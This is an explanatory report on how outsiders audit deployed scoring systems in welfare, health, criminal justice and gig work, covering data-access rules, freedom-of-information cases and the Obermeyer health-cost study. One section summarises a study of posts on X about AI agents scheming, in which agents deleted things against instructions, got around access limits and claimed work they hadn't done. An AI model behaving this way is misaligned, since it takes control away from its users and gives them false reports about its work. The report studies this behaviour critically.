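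These rules can hide the result an auditor is looking for. In the true counts, 19% of group C had an emergency admission, compared with about 8% of groups A and B. Group C has only 31 people, so the difference might be chance, or the model might underrate the group's needs. The released table does not show the difference at all. The researcher could add more years of data until the count passes the threshold. They could also request a statistical estimate of the difference, calculated before rounding, if the checkers consider it low-risk.

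Some rules are stricter. *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, from UK LLC, a British service that holds linked health-study data, bars researchers from publishing any count below ten, including zero. If the same rule applied to a lender that had approved none of 200 applicants from one district, a researcher could not publish that zero, even though it would be the most important number in the audit.

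### European and American privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. Data with names replaced by codes (pseudonymised data) is still personal data for a deployer that can link the codes back to people. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that such a file may not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone. That could help a researcher who needs only a few coarse columns. It is less likely to help with a file containing hundreds of entries per person, and the deployer still needs a legal ground for sharing either file.

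The GDPR's research exemptions let a holder reuse records for research that it collected for another purpose. They also let it process "special categories" of data for research if EU or national law provides for it and suitable safeguards are in place. These categories include ethnicity, religion and health, but not sex or age, so comparing men and women is legally simpler than comparing ethnic groups. The exemptions allow a deployer to share data but don't require it to. Because they partly depend on national law, a project that is legal in one country may not be in another.

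American law is narrower. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health providers, health insurers and their contractors, but not lenders. It offers two routes to de-identification, after which its restrictions no longer apply:

- **Safe Harbor.** The holder removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most of the postcode and all dates except the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone.
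- **Expert determination.** A qualified expert concludes, and documents, that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

Safe Harbor is easier to apply, but it can remove the evidence that a patient's emergency came after the model's score unless the holder first converts dates into intervals. An expert can sometimes keep more detail by reducing the risk of re-identification in other ways. HIPAA also allows a "limited data set" for research, which keeps dates and towns but removes names and other direct identifiers. That file isn't de-identified, so the researcher must sign a data use agreement.

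### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space will make secure environments the standard way to study health records across the EU. Under the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, a public body in each country will issue permits, and researchers will not be able to download personal data. They will get pseudonymised records only if anonymised ones are not enough for their purpose. KEI (2026) describes two kinds of application. One gives access to individual records inside a secure environment, and the other returns only statistics in answer to the applicant's question, much as in remote execution.

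The permitted purposes include testing and evaluating algorithms, so an audit of a hospital's model could qualify. The regulation came into force in March 2025, but its rules on research access start later. They will apply to most kinds of data from 26 March 2029 and to the rest, such as genomic data, from 26 March 2031, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025). As of December 2026, nobody can use the regulation to demand records. Patients will also be able to opt out, which could distort an audit if people who have had bad experiences with a hospital are more likely to do so.

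### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

A test for ethnic bias usually needs data on ethnicity, which many deployers have been wary of using. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act originally let providers of high-risk AI systems (the companies or agencies that develop them or have them developed) process special categories of data, including ethnicity, to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems. The change has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

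A bank or welfare agency can therefore use Article 4a to compare its own system's scores across ethnic groups. It may process sensitive data for this purpose only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. The EU's data-protection bodies had asked lawmakers in January to keep the strict-necessity test, the National Law Review reported. EDRi, a digital rights network, still thinks the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data (*AI Omnibus analysis*, 2026).

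Article 4a does little for outside researchers, because one of its conditions is that the sensitive data "are not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". That rules out sending researchers a file and seems to rule out giving them a login. Remote execution fits better because the deployer handles the records and the researcher receives only totals. Researchers may still be able to get the records through the GDPR's research exemptions.

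The deployer must also delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends, if that comes first. A researcher who returns a year later to check whether the correction worked may find that the ethnicity data has been deleted. And the new provision for deployers does not require them to look for bias, so a deployer that would rather not know can skip the test.

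### Nightingale Open Science

Nightingale Open Science shows what a secure environment designed for outsiders can offer. Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the health-cost study, set it up with $6 million in funding, according to Tech Brew's *A 40-terabyte dataset could make AI more useful to doctors*. It holds medical images and heart tracings from health systems in the US and elsewhere. Neuroanalytics' *Nightingale* lists datasets that include 175,000 breast biopsy slides, 104,000 heart tracings from a project on heart-attack risk and 64,000 chest X-rays for predicting fractures.

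Nightingale links each image to what later happened to the patient, using sources such as cancer registries and death records. Chicago Booth's *Nightingale Open Science* says the purpose is to let algorithms learn from outcomes rather than from a doctor's reading of the image.

Anyone doing non-profit research can apply, including company employees, but commercial use is forbidden. Users sign a data use agreement and don't have to share their research plans. They work on Nightingale's own servers, which store all the code they write. They can't download the patient data, but Nightingale Open Science's *Getting Started Guide* allows them to download their own derived works. However, Tech Brew reported in 2022 that users could not take models out, so anyone planning to train one should check the current terms.

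The patients did not give individual consent. Obermeyer told Tech Brew that asking hundreds of thousands of people for it would make the work impossible, and that HIPAA did not require it because the data were de-identified. Howard Chen, a Cleveland Clinic specialist in medical imaging who isn't involved in the project, worried that someone might still be able to identify a patient from such rich data.

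Chicago Booth's *Nightingale Open Science Expands Data Access* (April 2024) reported over 160 terabytes of data and users from more than 50 countries. It also announced that partner universities could host the data themselves, starting with a joint programme of two University of California campuses. Chicago Booth's site still invites researchers to explore the data, but its latest dated news of the project is from April 2024, so it's hard to tell how active Nightingale is now.

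The datasets it lists don't include any hospital system's scores, which is its main weakness for finding failures in deployed systems. A researcher with a copy of an image-reading model could run it on the X-rays and compare its predictions with what happened to the patients. This would test the model, but it wouldn't show whom a hospital treated or turned away because of the model.

### An environment that holds a system's scores

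One dataset in the ONS environment does include a deployed system's assessments, though from criminal justice. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use the Offender Assessment System (OASys) to record the risks and needs of people in custody or under supervision. Its calculators turn details such as age, gender and number of previous sanctions into a percentage risk of reconviction, according to Statewatch's *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*.

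ADR UK's *New assessment data to give insights into complex needs of offenders* (2024) describes more than 1,100 variables, covering assessments from January 2011 to December 2023. The data are much broader than the public COMPAS file and include ethnicity, offending history and assessments of the risk of reconviction and violence. Researchers can link them to court, prison and probation records to see what happened to people after their assessment.

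Like the COMPAS label, the linked outcomes still miss some offending, because people are reconvicted only if they are caught and prosecuted. Probation officers may also watch people with high scores more closely, which would make the scores look more accurate than they are. An audit of OASys would need another measure of offending to separate these effects.

Welfare, credit and farm insurance seem to have no similar environment that routinely gives outsiders a deployed system's scores alongside later outcomes. The OASys dataset shows that the obstacle isn't technical, because a government department has already put some of its most sensitive risk assessments in a secure environment.

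### Refusals, delays and trust

The most serious objection is that the holder can refuse a question it doesn't like. The Ministry of Justice uses OASys and also decides who may study the OASys data, according to its *MoJ Data First Offender Assessment dataset* (2024) and ADR UK's account of how to apply. Even a refusal that isn't hostile can block a whole subject. OpenSAFELY, for example, did not accept applications for health research beyond Covid-19 until 2026. It would help if someone other than the deployer made the decision. The European Health Data Space will work this way, and this already happens where American regulators hold confidential mortgage records. Nightingale avoids the problem by not asking users for their plans, but it still decides which datasets to offer.

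Critics also complain that the work is slow, which is only partly true of output checks. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports that staff finish most checks in under 30 minutes and have answered most requests in under seven days. Getting access can take far longer, and Obermeyer described negotiations with hospitals as taking years. The Ministry of Justice's *Data First* offers synthetic versions of its datasets, including the offender assessments, so that researchers can write their code while they wait. Even so, researchers using remote execution may need a new round of checks for each idea they want to publish, whereas they could try ten ideas in an afternoon with a downloaded file.

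Replication is harder too. Supporters reply that published code makes a study easier to check, and OpenSAFELY shares all of its users' code by default. A critic can read that code and find a faulty rule, but needs approval to run a corrected version. Even with approval, the checkers may object because, according to OpenSAFELY's older guide, adding one diagnosis code and rerunning a study can change the results by a handful of patients, which would reveal something about them. The researcher may have to wait until enough patients have moved in or out of the data. An auditor can reduce this problem by planning the alternative definitions in advance and requesting all the results together. The holder can help by keeping a frozen copy of the records.

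Finally, the outsider has to trust the deployer's file, because a public log proves that the code ran but not that the file was complete. A deployer could leave out an embarrassing month, or supply scores recalculated with a newer version of the model. Researchers can catch some of this by comparing monthly counts of decisions with official statistics. It also helps if a separate body hosts the data, as the ONS does for the Ministry of Justice, although the ministry still supplies the records. But if a welfare agency never logged the claims its staff turned away by phone, its own totals would match the file, and only the people who made those calls could show that claims were missing.

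## The case for gathering evidence without the deployer's cooperation

Investigative newsrooms, campaign groups and people who collect reports of AI incidents suspect that deployers who know their systems treat people badly are the least likely to publish data or let outsiders run tests, because they have the most to lose from an audit. If they are right, the data that deployers volunteer will mostly describe their better systems. To find the worst ones, outsiders have to rely on legal rights to information and on the people the systems affect.

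This is hard to prove, because nobody can compare the systems deployers hide with the ones they show. Some deployers do cooperate, as Amsterdam did and Rotterdam partly did. Others may not know they have a problem. The director of CNAF, which runs France's family benefits, told *Le Monde* that the agency had never audited any of its scoring models for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*. An agency that has never checked for bias has no results to share, even if it is willing to cooperate.

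### The French benefits model

Freedom-of-information laws require public bodies to release documents on request unless an exemption applies. Since 2010, CNAF, the French family benefits agency, has used a model to help choose which benefit recipients to investigate, and the model now scores more than 13 million households. Investigators can visit homes unannounced, question neighbours and search bank records.

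In late 2022 two campaign groups persuaded France's commission on access to documents that CNAF should release the code of its earlier models. Le Monde made its own request in June 2023. The newspaper received complete code for the models used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2020, and code for the current model with most of the input names hidden. CNAF also sent totals for the investigations that the current model had triggered.

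Le Monde and Lighthouse Reports concentrated on the 2014–2020 model, the latest one they could read in full. It has 33 inputs, such as the ages of a person's children and how many addresses they have had. The code gives each answer between −0.81 and +0.89 points, adds the points into a raw score *x*, and converts that into a risk between 0 and 1:

risk = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The cut-off for an investigation probably varied between regional offices. The journalists used a risk of 0.6, because 89% of the people the model flagged had at least that risk. Raising the raw score by a third of a point, from 0.08 to 0.41, raises the risk from 0.52 to 0.6, which is enough to turn someone the agency would leave alone into someone it might investigate. A single input could change the score by that much. A person's score fell if they had emailed the agency in the past two months, rose if their last email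 was three to four months old, and fell again at five months.

To find out who tended to get high scores, the journalists built profiles. For each one, they fixed a few traits, worked out the lowest and highest raw scores that someone with those traits could have, and averaged the risk curve between the two. A family with a stable income averaged 0.33, while a person who worked and received disability benefits averaged 0.66, which was above the cut-off.

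This average treats every raw score in the range as equally likely, but real households are not spread evenly across it. Traits also tend to occur together. For example, having a child aged 12 to 18 raises the score, but many parents of teenagers are over 34, which lowers it. The profiles are therefore good evidence about the formula but weaker evidence about how many disabled workers it flagged. CNAF's own analysis of 2015 investigations supports part of the finding. Single-parent families' share of investigations was more than twice their share of recipients.

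According to the totals, 35% of the households the current model flagged had to repay money, while 17% of its investigations found that CNAF owed the household money. Random checks in 2016 and 2017 found that about 15% of households owed money, so the model probably finds overpayments better than chance, although the figures come from different years. The journalists never received the outcome for each household, so they couldn't check whether the groups with high scores made more mistakes or how often the model flagged people who had made none. CNAF should be able to check both itself, because it trains its models on households it investigates at random every year.

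In October 2024, 15 organisations asked France's highest administrative court to ban CNAF's scoring algorithm, and ten more had joined them by January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The organisations also obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that, by their account, acknowledged discriminatory effects. In January 2026 CNAF published the code of its current model, which it had previously refused to do. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) lists every input and states that the agency has excluded nationality, gender, address and data on behaviour, such as people's contacts with the agency. La Quadrature du Net used the published code to argue in a court brief that the new model still discriminates.

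It's unclear how much the lawsuit influenced the release. CNAF describes the release as part of its own ethics programme, and it needed a new model anyway because of a change in how people report their income.

CNAF and Lighthouse Reports also give very different pictures of how often the model picks who is checked. CNAF stresses that the model picks fewer than 1% of its 31.5 million yearly checks, but only 2.5 million of the 31.5 million involve an inspector examining documents or meeting the recipient. Lighthouse Reports counted only the most intrusive investigations and found that a high score was the reason for nearly seven in ten.

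### Swedish outcomes without the model

Lighthouse Reports first asked Sweden's Social Insurance Agency about its fraud-scoring models in October 2021 and kept asking for three years. The agency refused almost every request. It would not even disclose how many people a model had flagged, saying that fraudsters could use the information. The reporters once asked for figures they knew were in the agency's annual reports, and it told them those were confidential too.

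The reporters eventually got data from the ISF, the public body that supervises the agency. The ISF had examined one of the models for a 2018 report and concluded that the model failed to treat people equally. The ISF still had the dataset and released it, although the agency had refused to. The model scored parents who claimed compensation for time off work with a sick child. The data cover 6,129 people investigated in 2017 and record whether investigators found a mistake in each claim. The model had selected 5,082 of these people, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

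The reporters used the random cases to estimate how often each group makes mistakes and what share of all applicants each group represents. Men made up 43.94% of the random cases, so the reporters estimated that 429,614 of the year's 977,730 applicants were men. With a sample this small, the true share could easily be three percentage points higher or lower. They then estimated how many people in each group had made no mistake and what fraction of those people the model had flagged.

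| Comparison | Chance of selection | Chance of a flag despite no mistake | Group for which flags were more often right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Over 1.5 times higher for women | Over 1.7 times higher for women | Men (1.08 times) |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 times higher for foreign background | 2.4 times higher for foreign background | Foreign background (1.20 times) |
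| No degree and degree | Over 3.3 times higher for no degree | Over 3 times higher for no degree | No degree (1.19 times) |
| Income below and above the median | About 3 times higher for lower income | Over 3 times higher for lower income | Lower income (1.09 times) |

The result for women is the clearest. In the random cases they made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often, and those selections were slightly less likely to be correct. In the other three comparisons the measures conflict, as they did for COMPAS. For example, among people who had made no mistake, the model was much more likely to flag those of foreign background, but its flags on this group were also more likely to be correct. Real differences in mistakes may explain part of these gaps, but they can't explain all of them, because each of these groups made up a larger share of the model's selections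 than of the mistakes in the random cases.

The reporters also obtained the agency's own test for equal treatment and applied it to the data. A group fails the first step if its share of the model's selections is at least double or at most half its share of the random cases, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Under this rule, men could make up 44% of the random cases and just over 22% of the model's selections without failing, even though the model would then have selected about three and a half times as many women as men. Only the higher-education group failed this step, and every group passed the next one, so the agency could have kept using the model unchanged.

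The agency's estimate that parents defraud this scheme of 800 million kronor (€69 million) a year relies on a questionable definition of fraud. Caseworkers checked a random sample of applications for days that the agency had wrongly paid. The agency counted every application with two or more such days as fraud, although nobody had investigated whether the parents meant to cheat. By this definition, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes are fraudulent. If the agency required four wrong days instead, the share would fall to about 6%.

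Because Lighthouse Reports never got the Swedish model's code or list of inputs, it couldn't explain why the model selected so many women. The Swedish data were also seven years old when it published its findings in 2024. They came in five versions, each with a different characteristic and no way to link them, so nobody could check how the model treated women of foreign background. In France, by contrast, Lighthouse Reports had a model to test but no individual outcomes.

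The investigation still helped prompt an inquiry by Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, in June 2025. IMY's opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse article as one of the reasons. In September the welfare agency replied that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY then closed the case without investigating further or ruling on whether the model had been lawful. Its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) explains that the processing it had planned to examine had ended. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, the agency said it had withdrawn the model to check whether it complied with the EU AI Act, and had no plans to bring it back because employers now send it absence data.

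### Fifty-one requests to Britain's benefits department

In Britain, the result of an information request can depend on who makes it and how long they persist. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) analysed 51 requests about automated fraud detection sent to the Department for Work and Pensions since 2018 through WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes requests and replies. The department fully answered seven, partly answered 24, refused 16 and said it did not hold the information for the other four. It released 44 documents in total.

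British public bodies are supposed to reply to freedom of information requests within 20 working days. Someone who is unhappy with the answer can ask for an internal review and then complain to the Information Commissioner, who oversees the law. In four cases the department released documents only after such a complaint, and one exchange that began in July 2022 lasted 14 months. People who accepted the first refusal went without documents that others eventually received. The department usually justified its refusals with an exemption for law enforcement, arguing that fraudsters could use the information to beat its systems.

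The most important release concerned a model that assigns risk scores to applications for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. If the score is high, a caseworker decides whether to pay or ask for more information. In February 2024 the department analysed the model's fairness. It later refused two people's requests for this type of analysis, then released it to another requester in August. Computer Weekly reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it covered, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. The disparities appeared both in whom the model referred and in the outcomes.

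Another reply revealed that the department sends caseworkers a random selection of applications that the model did not rate as high risk, without telling them which ones these are. The department uses these cases to check the model's accuracy, and outside researchers could use them much as the reporters used Sweden's random cases. But the department has refused requests for even the model's error rate.

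Currie and Spring found that early requests for specific documents did better than general questions about AI. It therefore helps to know what a document is called, and requesters often learned about a system from a sentence in an annual report. But the documents they obtained were mostly agreements and assessments, many of them heavily redacted, and only one examined bias in a system already in use. Researchers could learn what the department had concluded about its model, but they had no records to check that conclusion against.

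### Uber drivers' requests for their own data

Freedom-of-information laws don't usually cover private lenders and insurers, but data protection law in the EU and Britain lets people ask any organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds on them. One person's file shows little about how a system treats people in general, but researchers can combine the files of many volunteers.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) gathered evidence on 258 British Uber drivers and more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024, without relying on Uber's voluntary cooperation. The drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, to request their data from Uber. Each response contained 40 to 45 files. The researchers removed names and used the times to match payments to trips, because Uber had not included a trip number.

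They wanted to know what happened after Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in February 2023. Until then Uber had kept a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. It now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, and drivers can't see what the passenger paid. The files did include the fare, so the researchers could calculate Uber's share.

On average Uber still kept 25%, which agrees with its public statements that its share has stayed stable. But the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half the fare. It also took larger percentages of more expensive fares, which can raise its income without changing the average percentage. If one passenger pays £10 and another pays £40, Uber receives £12.50 by taking 25% of each fare. If it takes 10% of the small fare and 40% of the large one, the average percentage is still 25%, but Uber receives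 £17. The researchers estimated that the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips, before its other costs, had risen by 38% since 2020–22.

Drivers' inflation-adjusted hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a job, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall, because passenger demand and the number of drivers were also changing.

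The sample is another weakness. Uber has about 100,000 drivers in Britain, and those who sign up with a campaigning organisation may be unhappier with Uber than most. This matters more for the pay figures than for the finding that Uber's share now varies, because the records show the variation directly for over a hundred drivers and a huge number of trips. The method also depends on what the company chooses to record. From February 2022 until dynamic pricing began, the fare column did not match what passengers had paid, so the researchers have no figures for Uber's share in the year just before the change.

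Binns and colleagues point to an earlier campaign, OpenSCHUFA, that tried to use such requests to uncover bias in a widely used German credit score. One advantage for studying credit is that rejected applicants can request their data too, although their files can't show whether they would have repaid. Researchers would also need a partner with the time to recruit hundreds of people and pursue companies that don't answer. Binns and colleagues write that getting platforms to respond often took complaints to regulators and legal representation.

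### What incident databases record

Incident databases need no help from the deployer. The best known are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Each entry in the OECD's monitor gives a short summary, the industry, the type and severity of harm, who was affected and what the system did, with links to news articles. AI software writes the summary and an explanation of why the event counts as an incident.

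An entry in the database can represent anything from one person's complaint to hundreds of separate events. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), for example, is a single entry about a study of nearly 700 cases. It links to about 15 articles on the study. The software classified one of them as describing only potential harm and the others as describing harm that had already happened. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how often AI systems fail.

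*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) argues that databases like these miss many problems because they depend on the news. Journalists favour new or emotional stories with obvious harm, it points out, and a report can take months to reach a database. Proxy failures are especially easy to miss. At the hospital with ten patients, the five who missed out on extra nursing would have no reason to suspect the model, so there would be no story until someone had done the audit. Even after a story appeared, the monitor's entry would have no fields for the scores and outcomes another researcher would need to check it.

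### Nearly 700 incidents from posts on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, tried to avoid relying on the news by collecting what users post themselves. They were looking for "scheming", which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend. They also included related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction. They searched the social network X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and filtered them in four steps:

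1. They collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting deception or shock, and contained an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming. This left 183,420, which the study's abstract calls transcripts, although the filter deliberately let doubtful posts through.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
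4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and were left with 698 incidents.

To check the scoring, two people rated 52 posts by hand. The model agreed with their combined ratings slightly more than they had agreed with each other. Even so, 516 of the 698 incidents got a 5, the lowest score that counted. A 5 means that scheming or something like it is a more likely explanation than an ordinary error, but that the evidence is incomplete, the behaviour is minor or there is some doubt about the post. Most of the examples involve AI agents that write code or manage files. Some deleted things against instructions, got around limits on their access or claimed to have done work they hadn't.

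The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. The increase is therefore unlikely to have come only from more people talking about AI, but this doesn't show that AI systems became more likely to misbehave.

To see why, let *N* be the number of times people used AI systems in a month, *r* the share of those uses in which the system schemed, and *s* the share of those cases that someone noticed, posted on X and described well enough to pass the filters. The number of incidents in the dataset is then roughly

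*N* × *r* × *s*.

The data show only the product of *N*, *r* and *s*. If people used AI agents three times as much and became twice as likely to post good evidence, the count would rise almost fivefold even if *r* had fallen by 18%. Both changes are plausible because companies released several popular coding agents during those five months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations. A larger sample of posts would still leave *N* and *s* unknown, but a random audit sample would help because it includes cases where nothing went wrong.

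The dataset is more useful for showing that a type of behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, which takes only one well-documented case. It has been compared to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients can report reactions to medicines. Individual reports may be wrong, but together they can still help investigators decide where to look.

The posts offer very little evidence about welfare, health, credit or farming. The study doesn't count incidents by sector, but none of the examples it describes comes from a benefits office, hospital, lender or farm insurer. According to the study, X probably over-represents technology workers and under-represents uses in health care and government. Confidentiality rules also stop many professionals from posting what they see at work. People scored by these systems have even less to post. A chatbot user can take a screenshot of the conversation,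 but a benefit claimant may see only a letter asking for more documents, with no sign that a model selected the claimant.

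## Health: can a failure be seen without an independent measure of need?

Researchers found the best-documented proxy failure in health care because a hospital let them compare its algorithm's scores with its patients' medical records. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers extra nursing and more appointments with family doctors. By industry estimates, algorithms of this type score roughly 200 million people a year in the US. The researchers did not need the vendor's cooperation, since they contacted the company only after finishing their analysis.

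### One hospital's scores and records

The data covered insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. Counting each patient once per year of data gave 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients.

Each year the algorithm scored patients using their insurance claims from the year before, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. It sent the details of patients above the 55th percentile to their family doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

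The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted patients' total medical spending in the coming year. This was normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

### The calibration test

A calibration test checks whether a given score means the same thing for two groups. Let R be the score, Y an outcome, and B and W the Black and White patients. The algorithm passes if, at every score,

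E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B],

where E stands for the average. The result depends on which outcome the researcher uses for Y.

| Outcome at the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm nearly passes when judged by cost but fails when judged by illness, because Black patients at the 97th percentile had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

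The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, on average, than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, less trust in the health system and unequal treatment by doctors. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately therefore ranked Black patients below equally sick White patients. Northpointe's defence of COMPAS resembled the first two rows of the table, but the COMPAS file has no second outcome from which to produce a third row.

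The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many places in the programme were affected. They replaced a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and stopped when the patients at the margin were equally sick. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

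The count of conditions is not a fully independent measure of need, because it comes from the hospital's own diagnoses, which can miss illness in patients who seldom see a doctor. If that happened to Black patients here, the real gap in illness was larger than 26.3%. Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they exist only for patients who had the test. The finding is convincing because several measures with different weaknesses all support it.

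### The records behind each step

Each part of the study needed a different combination of fields from the same patients.

| Step | Fields needed | What happens if one is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test calibration on cost | Score, race, later cost | No one can tell whether the algorithm did the job its developers set |
| Test calibration on illness | Score, race, later diagnoses and test results | The algorithm looks fair, because only the cost test remains |
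| Explain the gap | Race, cost and illness for the same patient, and the algorithm's target | The gap is visible but its cause is a guess |
| Compare other targets | The previous year's claims and several later outcomes | No one can tell whether a different target would help |
| Check what doctors did | Score and enrolment decision | No one can tell whether doctors corrected the scores |

The dataset has to include each patient's race, even though the algorithm never used it. Without it, a researcher could see that patients with the same score differed in how sick they were, but not that the sicker ones were more often Black. The dataset also has to include dates, because the test compares a score made from one year's claims with the patient's health in the next. The test would be impossible if a hospital released scores and illnesses in separate files with no common patient number, even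 if both files were complete.

### Training models on other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their target: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3%.

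| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models look reasonable on all three outcomes, so a hospital could have defended any of them. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Even there, it is well below the 46.5% in the simulation, partly because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, while a model has to predict them.

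Avoidable cost, in the middle row, comes from the same insurance claims as total cost, but using it as the target raised the Black share by half. A researcher with only claims and race data, and no measure of illness, could have trained the first two models, noticed that they chose different people, and concluded that the choice of target needed attention. They could not have worked out which model was closer to need, because high emergency costs might mean that a patient is sicker, or that the patient lives near an emergency department and has no family doctor.

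Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking the same number at random from each score band would have given 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the Black share to 29.2%.

The vendor repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide and found the same problem. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the original target caused the bias, but weaker evidence of how much the new version would help patients, because a model trained partly on health should do better on a count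 of illnesses. When the paper came out, the vendor and the researchers were still working towards a version for general use.

### What a reader of the synthetic file can do

The law protects the hospital's records, so the researchers published their code with a synthetic file made in synthpop. The file has 48,784 patient-years, about half as many as the study, and includes the commercial score, costs, conditions, race and enrolment. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) say in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* that it is good enough to replicate the main analyses. This is more reassuring than the Rotterdam case, but we know the file is good enough only because the results from the real records are available for comparison.

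Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used the file in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converting the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. They used one part of the file to group patients whose records pointed to similar levels of illness, and another part to measure the score's average error in each group. Overall, the score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions, and 1.36 were observed. But it predicted 0.78 too few for a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, which made up about a third of all patient-years, and too many for the four healthier groups.

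The method separates two explanations for the racial gap. Black patients were more likely to be in the group whose illness the score underestimated, which included 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of White ones. Within that group, the score also underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'. Correcting the score for very sick patients in general would therefore fix only part of the problem.

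In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) used the file to test the common advice to give a model as much information as possible. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 inputs and the other on only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. However many places the programme had, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases.

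They also prove when this happens. Let Y be true need, Y′ the cost that stands in for it, X the inputs already in the model and Z an extra one. If the prediction is linear in Z, adding Z cannot bring it closer to true need, measured by average squared error, when

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs.

Cov is covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Suppose two patients have the same recorded diagnoses, but one lives far from the clinic. Distance predicts lower spending because that patient will make fewer visits. It may predict greater need, because someone who rarely sees a doctor and still has as many diagnoses is probably sicker than their record suggests. A cost model that uses distance would then give this patient a lower priority when they should have a higher one.

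Anyone with the cost file can calculate the second covariance, but the first requires a measure of need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a subset of people if measuring it for everyone would cost too much. A few hundred proper health assessments might be too few to train a model, but could still help a hospital decide which inputs to leave out.

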